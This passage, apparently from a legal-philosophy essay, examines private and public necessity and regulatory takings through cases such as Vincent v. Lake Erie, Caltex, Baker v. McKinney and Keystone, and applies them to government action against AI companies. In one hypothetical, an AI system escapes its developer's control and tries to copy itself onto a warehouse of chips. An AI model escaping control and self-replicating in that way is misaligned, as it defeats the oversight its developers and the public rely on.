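The amount is also a problem. O'Brien described the ship as more valuable than the dock, so if the company had to give up everything it gained, it might have owed far more than $500. A defender could reply that the gain was the use of the dock, which was worth something whatever happened to the ship, just as a patient's family has to pay the doctor even if the patient dies. Jaffey (2006), in *Duties and Liabilities in Private Law*, describes such a rule in English law, under which people who use property without permission owe a reasonable fee even if they do no damage. This solves the problem of the sunken ship. But under that rule the company would have owed something for the night even if the dock had not been damaged, and the Minnesota court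 awarded money only for the damage.

Keating (2005) argues in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie* that unjust enrichment is part of a broader idea of fairness. Before the crew acted, the company bore most of the risk from the storm because its ship was in danger. By holding the ship against the dock, the crew shifted some of the storm's cost onto people who had no stake in the ship. Keating argues that it is unfair to keep the benefit of a choice while leaving someone else with the cost. On this view, the company had to pay $500 because that was the cost it had shifted, regardless of the ship's value.

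Keating thinks necessity had extinguished the dock owners' right to keep the ship away, so the crew did nothing wrong by staying. But it would have been wrong for the company to save its ship by damaging the dock and then not pay for the damage. This resembles the specificationist idea of a property right with payment built into it. It also explains fairly well why the company would owe payment even if the ship had sunk. If I take my neighbour's ladder to rescue my cat and break the ladder, I should pay for it even if the rescue fails, because I stood to gain.

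But fairness depends on who bore the risk to begin with, which Lewis disputed. If dock owners accept the risk of storms when they go into business, the crew did not shift any cost onto them, and under Keating's principle the shipowner would have no reason to pay. Keating's account is more convincing for Ploof, who had no contract with Putnam, or for the backpacker. It seems the best of these explanations for their cases because it makes the debt depend on what they did with someone else's property and for whose sake, whether or not they succeeded.

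### Liability without fault

Keating also describes the company's duty as strict liability, which means that people have to pay for harm they cause even if they were careful. That rule alone is too broad, because it would also make the owner of a disabled ship pay if the ship drifted into a dock. O'Brien said that such an owner would owe nothing. The House of Lords had reached the same result in 1877, in a case that Christie describes. A ship ran aground while trying to reach a dock in a violent storm, rescuers took off the crew, and when the tide rose the empty ship did more than £2,800 of damage. The owner did not have to pay, because nobody had caused the damage negligently or wilfully.

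Christie thinks the English case supports the dissent in Vincent. But the sailors in that case had left their ship, whereas the crew of the Reynolds kept her tied all night to the dock she was damaging. So strict liability fits both decisions if it applies only to people who knowingly use someone else's property for their own benefit. Keating's account supplies this condition, which suggests that fairness mostly explains the decisions and that "strict liability" is mainly a name for the result.

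Some philosophers of law think the company committed a wrong even though it was right to keep the ship at the dock. John Gardner compared this to arriving late for work because you stopped to help a mugging victim. He thought you would be justified but would still have wronged your employer. He accepted the surprising consequence that the dock's owners could have used reasonable force to remove the ship and the crew could have used reasonable force to stay. Jaffey objects that a legal system has to tell people what to do, and that Ploof contradicts Gardner's view because the court held that untying the boat was wrongful.

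Matthew Kramer holds that the company had a duty to keep off the dock and was breaching it, but that the dock's owners were not free to enforce the duty during the emergency. This is consistent with Ploof. Jaffey still finds it odd to say that the company had a duty not to use the dock and was also free to use it. He says that if the emergency changed anything, it is simpler to suppose that it suspended the duty. A judge who could have reached Duluth in time would surely have ordered the dock's owners to let the ship stay.

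Kramer might answer that we can infer the duty from the later debt. But as with the backpacker, that inference holds only if nothing else can explain the debt. Jaffey offers another explanation. He argues that private law contains "primary liabilities", which are duties to pay that do not arise from any wrong. On his view, the company had such a liability for what it did to the dock. This avoids contradicting Ploof, and it lets people pay without admitting fault. Jaffey still has to explain why this act created a liability when an accident would not have. Keating's appeal to fairness could explain that without the claim that leaving the damage unpaid is a wrong.

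### When a life is at stake

Nothing in the opinions suggests that the crew of the Reynolds were in danger. Yet philosophers often use the case to show that people have to pay for property they destroy to save a life. Christie thinks this is a mistake, and that the law does not require anyone to pay if neither the person who destroys the property nor the person saved was at fault for the danger.

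His best authority is Mouse's Case, an English decision from 1609 that Munson cited with approval in Ploof. A barge was carrying forty-seven passengers from Gravesend to London when a storm threatened to sink it, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the barge. The court held that this was lawful. If the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the casket's owner could sue him, but if the storm alone was to blame, everyone had to bear his own loss. Christie also cites a case from the 1950s in which a tanker in difficulty discharged oil to avoid breaking up, which would have endangered the crew. The oil fouled someone's property, and the House of Lords held that the tanker's owners were not liable because they had not been negligent.

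He found only one decision that clearly supports the Restatement's rule. In Texas in 1974, a driver swerved onto someone's land to avoid an oncoming vehicle and had to pay for $270 of damage. The court relied on the Restatement, so its decision was hardly independent evidence for the rule.

Mouse's Case may support Christie less than it seems to. The casket's weight added to the danger, and its owner lost little when it was thrown overboard because it would have sunk with the barge anyway, whereas the dock at Duluth was not going to sink. Christie notes that under modern maritime law, the owners of the ship and cargo would all share the loss of the casket, while the passengers would pay nothing for having their lives saved. He takes this as support for his view, and it does show that the law treats saving lives differently, but it also spares the casket's owner from bearing the whole loss.

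Christie's other argument is about incentives. A pilot who has to make a forced landing might have to choose between a smooth field of expensive flowers and rocky waste ground. If he would have to pay for the flowers, he might choose the rocks and put his passengers in more danger. Christie thinks it is even worse to charge someone who was in no danger and stepped in to save a stranger. Despite his general rule, Bohlen also thought that people who destroy property to save others, and not themselves, should owe nothing. The legal scholar Robert Keeton doubted that such rescuers had to pay.

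These are good reasons not to make the rescuer pay, but weaker reasons to leave the owner uncompensated, since the airline or the passengers could pay for the flowers. Keating's argument also seems no weaker when more is at stake, because a man who uses someone else's property to save his life gains more than one who uses it to save his ship.

Christie accepts that saving a life may create moral duties, but he doubts that they always include a debt for the full loss. A man with very little money may not have to spend it all on repairs, and a rich owner might be insulted if he tried. The duty may require only gratitude in some cases and more than full replacement value in others. This is a reasonable view of what individuals owe each other, but it is not much help to a court that has to set a sum.

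### What the theologians thought

The example of the starving man in O'Brien's opinion has a longer history than O'Brien indicated. Weinrib's 2025 lecture *Theology in Vincent v Lake Erie* explains that medieval and early modern theologians disagreed about whether such a man has to pay for what he takes. They were trying to reconcile three ideas: people held everything in common in the Garden of Eden, they divided things into private property after the Fall, and a person in extreme need may still use what belongs to someone else.

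If private property had abolished the original common right, it would be hard to explain why a starving man may take bread. If it only limited that right, some of it might remain for emergencies. Some theologians treated his need as a matter of justice, which affected how the owner's right operated, and said he had to compensate the owner for any damage. Others treated it as a matter of charity and said he owed nothing, presumably because nobody has to repay alms.

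O'Brien cited the theologians only for the view that the man may take the food, and added the debt himself. He wrote as if nobody could deny the debt, but some of the theologians did. Weinrib thinks the case still puzzles people because they take the questions in the wrong order. In his view, they need to distinguish the scope of a right, or what it covers, from its operation in particular circumstances. In an earlier lecture, he had described the privilege of necessity as narrowing the effect of the owner's right through conditions that justify infringing it. On this account, an owner's right can cover the dock and entitle him to payment even when he cannot use it to send a ship away. This is close to Thomson's position, and a specificationist would still ask why the right should not include an exception for emergencies from the start.

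### Why the dock was an easy case

O'Brien ended his opinion by setting aside two kinds of case. In the first, the danger comes from the plaintiff's own property, and someone has to destroy it to prevent a disaster. That did not describe the dock, which had not threatened anyone. It could describe an AI company whose own model is the danger, so such a company would find little support in his opinion. In the second, nobody could control the damage. The shipowner had to pay because its crew chose to use the dock, much as a government would choose to halt a training run.

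Finally, the company that damaged the dock also benefited from using it, so the court did not have to choose between charging the party that did the damage and the party that benefited. Governments usually act to protect other people, so an official who halts a dangerous training run is in that respect closer to Bohlen's rescuer than to the owner of the Reynolds, which saved its own ship.

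## Why does the state often pay nothing when it destroys property in an emergency?

The owner of the Reynolds had to pay $500 for damaging a dock to save the ship. If the city of Duluth had blown up the same dock to stop a fire, it might have owed nothing. The city could have invoked public necessity, the legal privilege to use or destroy private property to save the public from disaster. *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights* (Cohan, 2007) gives the general rule that nobody owes the owner anything, although there are many exceptions. This rule seems backwards, since the public gains more than a single shipowner and can spread the cost over far more people.

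The rule seems even stranger in the United States, where the Fifth Amendment provides that private property shall not "be taken for public use ...". Just compensation normally means the property's fair market value. American courts have therefore had to explain why officials who destroy a house for the public's sake have not taken it for public use.

### Two fires

On 24 December 1849, a fire was spreading through San Francisco. John Geary, the city's alcalde (chief magistrate), blew up a house and store belonging to Pascal Surocco and others to try to stop it. The fire reached the site within minutes and burned past it. The owners sued Geary for $65,000 and won $7,500 at trial, but lost on appeal to the California Supreme Court in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

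Chief Justice Murray wrote that the right to destroy a building to stop a fire came from natural law, which he thought older than any government. A house that is about to spread the flames becomes a nuisance, he said, and anyone may remove it. Otherwise one stubborn owner could ruin a city by refusing to give up a building that was going to burn anyway. He held that the constitutional promise of compensation did not apply because it covered only eminent domain, the state's power to take property for public purposes. Geary had acted for the city and its residents and "not properly" for the state.

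That last step is weak, because a fire that threatens a whole city is about as public as a matter can be. Murray may have been uneasy about the step himself, since he pointed out that the legislature could provide for compensation and hoped it would address the problem.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879). Boston's fire engineers had demolished a building that was not yet burning, and this time the demolition stopped the fire. The Court said that at common law everyone had the right to destroy property when it was really necessary to stop a fire, and that the owner had no remedy. A Massachusetts statute compensated some such owners, but the claimant could not show that the engineers had given the order in the way it required. Sotomayor (2024), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, points out that *Bowditch* was a decision about state law and that courts only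 later used it to interpret the Fifth Amendment.

### Two sets of oil terminals

The most important of those later cases arose from the Second World War. Several oil companies owned wharves, pipelines and storage tanks in the Pandacan district of Manila. As Japanese forces advanced in December 1941, the US Army told the companies that it was requisitioning the depots, and its engineers spent several days laying explosives. The engineers detonated the explosives at 5:40 p.m. on 31 December, while Japanese troops were entering the city.

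After the war the government paid for the oil and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The companies conceded that the Army had been entitled to destroy the terminals, and asked only for their value. They won in the Court of Claims but lost in the Supreme Court. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc*, Vinson (1952) held for the majority that the Fifth Amendment is "no comprehensive promise" to make good every loss in a war. The Army had destroyed the terminals so that the enemy could not use them, just as a retreating Union army had destroyed railway bridges in the Civil War. It had not kept the terminals for its own use, as it would have a requisitioned truck.

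Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He argued that the terminals were not a nuisance, and that by destroying them to help win the war, the Army had used them for the common good as surely as if it had requisitioned food or animals, so the public should pay. I find it hard to see what is wrong with this argument. It can hardly matter to an owner whether the Army burns his petrol in a tank engine or on the ground, and the government paid for the petrol either way.

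British judges reached the opposite result on almost the same facts. In 1942 British forces demolished oil installations near Rangoon to keep them from the Japanese. In Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate, reported in 1965, the House of Lords ruled for the owners by three to two. The majority agreed that the demolition was lawful, but held that the Crown had to pay for property it had deliberately destroyed. They made an exception for damage that troops do in battle.

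Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully destroys in war. The Act applied to past losses as well as future ones, so the owners lost the right they had won.

The judges in the two countries disagreed mainly about whether the decision to destroy matters. Vinson thought calling the Army's act deliberate was only a label. The Lords thought the decision distinguished the owners' loss from the ordinary misfortunes of war, much as O'Brien had distinguished deliberate damage from accidents in Vincent. The Lords seem to me to have the better argument, but Parliament's reply was not unreasonable. Millions of people had lost homes and relatives in the war and received much less than they had lost, and it isn't obvious that an oil company should have been compensated before them.

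### The property was lost anyway

Geary's best argument was that the house would have burned whatever he did. The oil companies were in a similar position, because the Japanese would have captured the terminals if the Army hadn't destroyed them. Nobody seems to lose much when an official destroys something its owner was about to lose anyway.

This is a good reason to pay such an owner very little, but it doesn't require a special rule. A house that is about to be destroyed anyway has almost no market value, so awarding its full market value would cost the city very little. The terminals were worth more because their owners might have recovered something after the war, and a court could have included that possibility in its valuation.

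When property would have been destroyed anyway, courts can also ask what caused the loss. In 2017 a firefighting crew under federal direction burned grass and timber on two Montana ranches to stop a wildfire, and the owners sued. In *McDonough Family Land, LP v. United States* (2025), Judge Kaplan of the Court of Federal Claims held that the owners had to prove they would have been better off if the government had done nothing. They failed to do so, so the judge did not have to decide whether public necessity applied.

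The argument also doesn't fit all the cases in which owners lost. Surocco and his co-owners were carrying their goods out when Geary stopped them, and could have saved more of them, perhaps all. Murray denied compensation for the goods anyway, because waiting for owners to empty their houses would often make the demolition useless. That explains why Geary didn't have to wait, but the fire would not have destroyed the goods that the owners still had time to remove.

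*Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), which concerned another building destroyed during the same fire, is even harder to explain. Referees found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed the building, but the owner sued the city and lost, as the same court confirmed a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. The judges may have been mostly worried about holding a city liable for its magistrate's actions. But if inevitable loss were the reason for not paying, Dunbar should have had a much better claim than Surocco.

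### Officials must not hesitate

In a footnote, Vinson quoted an old story about the Great Fire of London in 1666. In the story, the Lord Mayor refused to order the demolition of forty wooden houses because he feared their owners would sue him for trespass, and half the city burned as a result. An official who has minutes to decide whether to blow up a street should not have to worry about being held personally liable.

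The story is a strong argument for protecting the Lord Mayor, but not for leaving the forty owners unpaid, since London could have paid them. Surocco sued Geary personally, and Murray framed the question as whether the person who destroys a house is personally liable. An official has much less to fear if the city pays instead.

The Minnesota Supreme Court, which had decided Vincent in 1910, drew this distinction in Wegner v. Milwaukee Mutual (1991). An armed suspect had hidden in Harriet Wegner's house in Minneapolis, and the police did about $71,000 of damage driving him out with tear gas and flash grenades. The court held that the officers were not personally liable but that the city had to pay, because it would be unfair to make one innocent homeowner pay for damage done to protect the whole community. Her claim was stronger because the state constitution requires payment for property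 that the government destroys or damages, as well as for property that it takes.

One could reply that officials care about their city's budget as well as their own. A police chief who expects the city to be billed $71,000 might wait another hour before sending for the tear gas. That may not be bad if waiting is safe, and when it isn't, most officials probably don't calculate the cost first. Vinson himself doubted that the Army gave any thought to "the legal niceties" before it blew up the terminals. If so, having to pay for them would not have slowed it down.

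### Everyone gains from the rule

A third justification is that nobody knows whose house will be in the path of the next fire, so everyone is safer if officials may destroy any house to save the rest. On this view, an owner who loses her house has no complaint, because the same rule had been protecting her.

However, a city's power to destroy houses protects everyone even if the city compensates the owners. People who did not yet know whose house would be hit would surely prefer a small tax to a small chance of losing their homes. Geary's own lawyers came close to admitting this. They argued that if anyone had to pay Surocco, it should be the neighbours whose buildings the demolition was meant to save. They compared this to general average, the maritime rule for sharing the loss of cargo thrown overboard.

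The justification is even less convincing when the owner gains almost nothing. Vicki Baker had retired to Montana and was selling her house in McKinney, Texas. On 25 July 2020 a former handyman, Wesley Little, took a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped to the house, and Baker's daughter raised the alarm. Little released the girl but stayed in the attic with a gun and told the police that he meant to shoot it out. The police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew the doors in and flattened the fence with an armoured vehicle, causing about $50,000 in damage. When they got inside, they found that he had killed himself. Baker's insurer and the city both refused to pay. Sotomayor notes that home insurance generally excludes damage done by the government.

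Everyone agreed that the police had acted properly. Baker was in much the same position as Feinberg's cabin owner, except that her intruders were acting for the public and she received no compensation.

### Innocent owners and the police

Baker sued the city and a jury awarded her nearly $60,000, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned the award. In Higginson's *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the court held that the Fifth Amendment does not require payment when officers have to damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker lost partly because she had never denied that the damage was necessary. She might have had a better claim if the police had been careless or excessive.

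The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in November 2024, without deciding who was right. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately that the question was serious and still open. She observed that McKinney would certainly have had to pay if it had knocked the house down to build a park. She read Bowditch and Caltex as cases about property that was going to be destroyed anyway, whereas the damage to Baker's house was "necessary, but not inevitable". This reading favors owners more than the opinions themselves do, because the Court did not say in either case that it would have ruled differently if the building might have survived.

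Other courts have protected owners even less than the Fifth Circuit did. In 2015 police in Greenwood Village, Colorado, spent nineteen hours trying to remove an armed man from Leo Lech's house and left it beyond repair. In Lech v. Jackson (2019) the Tenth Circuit held that no taking had occurred, because the police were using the police power, a state's general authority to protect public health and safety, and not eminent domain. On this view a court need not ask whether there was an emergency. But this makes the owner's claim depend on which power the government says it was using, even though destroying a house for safety benefits the public at least as much as clearing it for a road.

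In 2025 two more appeals courts ruled against owners. Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026) describes how police in South Bend, Indiana, wrecked Amy Hadley's home because they wrongly thought a fugitive was inside. She lost in the Seventh Circuit, which had held since 2011 that the Fifth Amendment does not cover damage done under powers other than eminent domain. In Los Angeles, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters into Carlos Pena's print shop during a thirteen-hour standoff with a fugitive inside. He lost in the Ninth Circuit, in Bennett and Friedland's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025).

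The Ninth Circuit avoided the Tenth Circuit's sweeping rule and, according to The New Republic, held only that there is no taking when officers act "reasonably in the necessary defense of public safety". Bond Case Briefs' *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025) explains that, in the court's view, a hostile force outside the city's control had seized the shop, and the city would have failed in its duty if it had not acted. Pena's shop differs from the terminals in Manila, despite the resemblance this reasoning suggests. The police were not keeping his printers out of enemy hands, and Pena could have gone back to work once they had the fugitive if the shop had still been usable.

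Hadley and Pena asked the Supreme Court to hear their cases. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *When the police break and enter, who do you call for help?* supported them, arguing that the necessity exception covers only uncontained city fires and wartime demolition. The Court declined both cases, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), whose lawyers represent the owners, and Hadley is now seeking compensation in the state courts.

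Recent rulings give owners some hope. In May 2026 Baker finally won $59,656.59, the jury's full award, in the Fifth Circuit's *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2026). The court applied the Texas constitution, which also covers property that the government damages or destroys, and did not change its view of the Fifth Amendment. It followed *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980), in which the Texas Supreme Court allowed a claim by people whose house the police burned while trying to recapture three escaped convicts. In September 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court also refused to let the state escape a claim merely by invoking the police power, as the property-law blog inversecondemnation reports in *SWAT takings*.

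So an innocent owner's chances of compensation now depend heavily on the state she lives in. In Texas, though, the court in Steele accepted that a city might owe nothing in a war, riot, pestilence or "other great public calamity". Under that rule, an owner gets paid if the police wreck her house to catch three convicts but may not if they wreck it to stop a plague, even though stopping the plague benefits her neighbours more. It may be impossible to pay everyone after a real calamity, but that is a reason to pay less, or more slowly, rather than nothing.

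### A danger without a date

Governments can't avoid paying just by calling something an emergency. In the summer of 2008, as wildfires burned in California's Shasta-Trinity National Forest, the US Forest Service lit fires on and beside land belonging to the TrinCo Investment Company and another owner, to burn up wood that might have fed the wildfires. The owners said this destroyed 1,782 acres of timber worth about $6.6 million, and that the wildfires would never have reached that timber.

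A lower court dismissed their claim because it thought public necessity covers anything the government does to fight a fire. In Benson's *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the government must show an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was actually necessary. Only about 2 per cent of the forest was in flames at the time, and the court thought it would be remarkable if the government could burn a private owner's trees for free when burning its own would have worked as well. The ruling let the owners pursue their claim but did not decide whether they would win. Shapiro (2026), in *Of Fires and Floods*, reports that owners are now seeking billions of dollars for damage from federal firefighting, and he considers the present tests muddled.

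The TrinCo test is much harder to apply to a grave danger with no predictable date. Suppose engineers find a crack in a levee above a town. The levee has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and the only way to make the town safe is to flood a farm permanently. The disaster is not imminent in any particular week. Yet if nobody acts, the chance that the levee fails within the next century is about 63 per cent, and it may fail without warning.

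If "imminent" means "about to happen", the government can't rely on necessity, and flooding the farm is an ordinary taking that it has to pay for. But it could also mean that this is the last good chance to act. Mitchell v. Harmony, an 1851 Supreme Court decision that Benson quotes, gives some support to both readings, because it required either a danger that was "immediate and impending" or a necessity too urgent to "admit delay". If the crack will be impossible to reach once the autumn rains begin, the second condition might hold in September even if the levee would probably stand for decades.

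I think courts would mostly prefer the first reading, with decent reason. When a danger is years away, a legislature has time to decide how to respond and to set aside money for the people who will lose by its decision. Geary did not have that time. This explains why he could not pay Surocco before the explosion, but it does not explain why the city could not pay Surocco in January.

The difference could determine whether the owner of a warehouse full of AI chips is paid. Suppose a dangerous AI system, built by someone else, has escaped its developer's control and is about to copy itself onto the chips. If the government blows up the warehouse that night, its position is close to the Army's in Manila, and under Caltex the owner would probably get nothing from the Fifth Amendment. Now suppose the government destroys the chips three years earlier, because experts think such a system may well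 appear and that by then it will be too late to act. Even if the experts are right, the danger is probably not imminent enough for the necessity defence, and the owner should be paid.

Neither owner did anything wrong, and both lost the same chips for the same purpose. If anything, the second deserves less sympathy, because he had more time to prepare. These rules also give the government a reason to wait until the last moment, when it could destroy the chips without paying for them but doing so would be least likely to work.

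## When does a regulation count as a taking that must be paid for?

In all the cases so far, somebody damaged or destroyed the owner's property. But a government that fears what people might do with AI chips could leave them in the warehouse and forbid their owner to use them for large training runs. He would keep every chip, but he might lose almost as much money as if soldiers had blown up the building. In the United States, what the government owes him depends mainly on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires just compensation for private property taken for public use.

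The Takings Clause lets the government take property, on the assumption that it will sometimes have good reason to, but requires it to pay. Shafer-Landau's petrol station owner has much the same kind of right. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, Chief Justice Roberts traced the idea to a clause of Magna Carta that stopped officials from taking corn without paying. Americans probably put it in their constitution because armies had seized horses and other supplies during the Revolutionary War. Until 1922, Roberts wrote, the Takings Clause protected owners only against direct appropriation. A rule that left the owner in possession did not count as a taking, however much it cost him.

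### A house above a coal mine

In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of some land and kept the coal underneath. The deed let the company remove all the coal, and the buyer accepted the risk and gave up any claim for damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which banned mining anthracite in ways that made houses, streets or public buildings sink. The company then told the Mahons, who held their house under the 1878 deed, that it was about to mine beneath them, and they sued to stop it. They won in the state's highest court but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922).

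Justice Holmes accepted that "Government hardly could go on" if it had to pay whenever a change in the law reduced the value of someone's property. But he thought there had to be a limit, or legislatures would gradually regulate private property out of existence. His rule was that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking". Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of Regulatory Takings Law* (2022) points out that this principle was new and applied even to laws protecting public health and safety.

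Holmes gave several reasons for thinking the Kohler Act went too far. The case concerned a single private house. The Act mostly did not apply where the same person owned the surface and the coal, which suggested the public's interest was limited. The company could protect people's lives by warning them, as it had warned the Mahons. The company's loss was great, because coal is worth nothing to an owner who may not mine it. Holmes thought making coal unprofitable to mine had nearly the same effect as appropriating it.

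Holmes contrasted the Act with an earlier law that required owners of neighbouring mines to leave a pillar of coal along their boundary. Each owner gave up some coal, but the pillar protected each mine if the other flooded. Holmes called this "an average reciprocity of advantage", and lawyers still use the phrase for rules that benefit the people they burden.

Justice Brandeis dissented, saying that the state had not taken the coal or used it, and had only stopped the company from mining in a way that endangered the public. He argued that if the mining had released poisonous gas, nobody would have expected Pennsylvania to buy the coalfield before stopping it. He also thought that warnings were not enough. This last objection is weak for the Mahons, who could have moved out for a while, but good for the rest of the Act, since streets and gas mains can't be moved out of danger.

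Holmes assumed that Pennsylvania had an emergency serious enough to justify taking the coal and paying for it. He asked who should bear the loss, and the same question arises about the backpacker once everyone agrees that he may break the window. Holmes also wondered whether the rule about blowing up houses to stop fires owed as much to tradition as to principle. But he gave later judges little help in applying his own rule, and Spiegelman, in *A Landmark Centennial From a Land Marked By the Past*, thinks that his main argument was right but complains that he never explained what "too far" meant.

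### Four steps

Later decisions have turned Holmes's rule into a test that a court can work through in order:

1. Did the owner have private property in the thing? If not, the government owes nothing under the clause.
2. Did the government physically take or occupy the property, or make the owner let other people in? If so, it has to pay, even if the loss is small.
3. If it only regulated the property, did it leave the owner with no economically beneficial use at all? If so, it has to pay, unless existing law already forbade the use.
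4. If some use remains, do three factors favor the owner? They are the economic impact of the rule, how far it upset expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested, and the character of the government's action.

The first step, asking whether the claimant had a property right at all, resembles Feinberg's distinction between a claim-right and a liberty. Maryland once required oyster packers to hand over a tenth of their shells, and the Court upheld the requirement. Roberts explained in Horne that the wild oysters had belonged to the state, not to the packers. Ideas and inventions are harder to classify. Musser (2026) reports in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, but that patents may not qualify. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government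 infringes their patents.

At the second step, neither the size of the loss nor the reason for the government's action matters. In Loretto v. Teleprompter (1982), New York required landlords to let a cable company install its equipment. The box on Jean Loretto's roof took up very little space, and she could still rent out or sell the building, but the Court held that the state had taken her property. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), California allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court held that this was also a physical taking, because the growers had lost the right to keep people out. It added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, so a government could probably send inspectors into data centres without paying compensation.

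Owners try hard to win at this step because they have much less chance later. For example, an owner of water rights recently argued that the federal government had physically taken its water by redirecting it, but a lower court classified the action as regulation. *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026), by WLF, a legal group that sides with property owners, explains that this classification greatly reduces the owner's chance of compensation. WLF had asked the Supreme Court to take the case and overhaul the law on regulatory takings, but the Court declined on 2 March 2026.

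The third step comes from Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992). David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots where he planned to build houses. Two years later South Carolina banned building there, and a trial judge found that the lots had become worthless. The Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the state's law of property and nuisance already prohibited that use. One of its examples was a nuclear power station built on an earthquake fault. The state could order the owner to remove it without compensation, even if the land had no other productive use, because the owner had never had a right to run a nuclear plant there.

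Under this rule, a small difference in loss can decide whether an owner is paid. Justice Scalia, who wrote the majority opinion, admitted that an owner who loses 95 per cent of his land's value might get nothing while one who loses all of it is paid in full. He thought this no stranger than the existing rule for highways, under which the state must pay for the land it builds on but may owe nothing to a neighbour whose property the highway makes almost worthless. That comparison shows that the law was already inconsistent, which is a weak reason to add another inconsistency.

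Most regulations leave the owner some use of the property, so courts decide most cases at the fourth step. Its factors come from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). The city had refused to let Penn Central build an office tower of more than fifty storeys above Grand Central Terminal. The Court found no taking, partly because the company could still run the station profitably and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites.

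The second of the three factors, the owner's expectations, can defeat a company's claim if the company knew its business was likely to face new rules. Ohio temporarily shut down some injection wells after earthquakes, and in April 2026 its supreme court held that this was not a taking. Inverse Condemnation's *Penn Central* reports the court's reasoning that the operator worked in a highly regulated industry and had known about the risk of further regulation when it bought the property. By this reasoning, an AI company that built a data centre before anyone had proposed limiting training runs would have a better claim than one that built during a public debate about such limits.

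The third factor, the character of the government's action, is vaguer, and Musser calls its meaning "often mysterious". Courts are more willing to find a taking when the action resembles a physical invasion than when it adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life for the common good. Owners sometimes win even when the government has only regulated their property. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review a dispute over increasingly restrictive zoning in the Florida Keys, leaving in place a ruling that the city had failed to compensate the landowners properly (Bolado, 2026, *High Court Won't Hear Florida Takings Case*).

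### Twenty-seven million tons of coal

At the third and fourth steps, a court measures the owner's loss as a fraction of the value of the whole property (the denominator). The court first has to decide what counts as the whole property, and that decision can settle the case.

The numbers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Keystone Bituminous Coal Assn. v. DeBenedictis* (1987) make this easy to see. In 1966 Pennsylvania had passed another law against mining that made buildings sink, and officials generally required companies to leave half of the coal under any protected building. The companies said that this had forced them to leave almost 27 million tons in thirteen mines, which held 1.46 billion tons altogether. They also said that only about 75 per cent of their coal could be mined profitably in any case. So the share they lost depends on what it is a share of:

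| What counts as the whole property | Share lost |
|---|---|
| The coal that had to stay in the ground | 100% |
| All the coal in the worst-affected mine | 9.4% |
| The profitable coal in all thirteen mines | About 2.5% at most |
| All the coal in all thirteen mines | Under 2% |

Five of the nine justices compared the companies' loss with all of their coal, which made the loss very small, and the companies lost the case. If the justices had counted only the coal that had to stay in the ground as the property, the loss would have been total, and the companies would have had a strong argument under the rule the Court adopted five years later in Lucas.

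Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that courts should look at an owner's property as a whole. Otherwise, he said, a rule requiring houses to stand a certain distance from the edge of a plot would be a taking of the empty strip. He also noted that the companies had not shown that even one mine had become unprofitable. The companies also argued that Pennsylvania treats the right to support the surface, or to let it sink, as separate property that people can buy and sell. The law seemed to have destroyed that property completely. Stevens refused to let the result depend on such "legalistic distinctions", because the right was useful only to someone who also owned the coal or the surface.

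Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the 27 million tons were easy to identify and that coal is of almost no use to its owner unless it is mined. For the companies, the state might as well have dug up the coal and kept it, and even Stevens agreed that the state would have had to pay if it had done that. If the companies would have made a profit of $10 on each ton, they lose about $270 million whether the state removes the coal or orders them to leave it in the ground, but the state owes them compensation only if it removes the coal.

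Rehnquist also said that the differences between this law and the Kohler Act were almost trivial. He had a point, since the Kohler Act had also mentioned collapsed streets and loss of life, and in 1922 Holmes had asked only whether the company could profitably mine "certain coal". Stevens answered that Holmes must have meant the company could no longer mine at a profit at all. Brandeis had argued in his 1922 dissent that the loss should be compared with the value of the whole property, and the 1987 majority largely agreed.

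This approach has an odd result when owners differ in size. Suppose two companies each have to leave a million tons of coal in the ground, but one owns 2 million tons and the other owns 100 million. The first loses half its coal and the second loses 1 per cent, so only the first has much hope of being paid. This makes sense if the aim is to protect owners from ruin, but less sense if the aim is to pay people for what they give up for the public, because both companies gave up the same amount. The largest AI companies would usually be in the second company's position.

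An owner might divide its property among several companies so that a regulation takes a larger share of what one company owns. Brandeis had already objected that owners could not gain rights against the public by splitting up their property. In Murr v. Wisconsin (2017), the Court treated two neighbouring riverside lots as one property after considering how local law treated them, their physical features and how each affected the other's value. This approach makes it harder for owners to choose the property against which their loss is measured, but also to predict which property a court will use.

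### Raisins and beaches

Chips are movable goods, which the law protects less than land against regulation. The Court said in Lucas that because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, anyone who owns goods should know that a new rule might make those goods worthless. It did not think landowners should have to expect the same.

It is unclear whether the rule about total loss applies to goods. Musser describes a case in which Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies disclose their secret formulas. Two appeals judges agreed the companies should win, but one of them thought the rule covered only land. The reason given in Lucas is also somewhat circular. Owners' expectations about their goods depend partly on what courts have allowed governments to do, so those expectations can't fully explain why courts should allow it.

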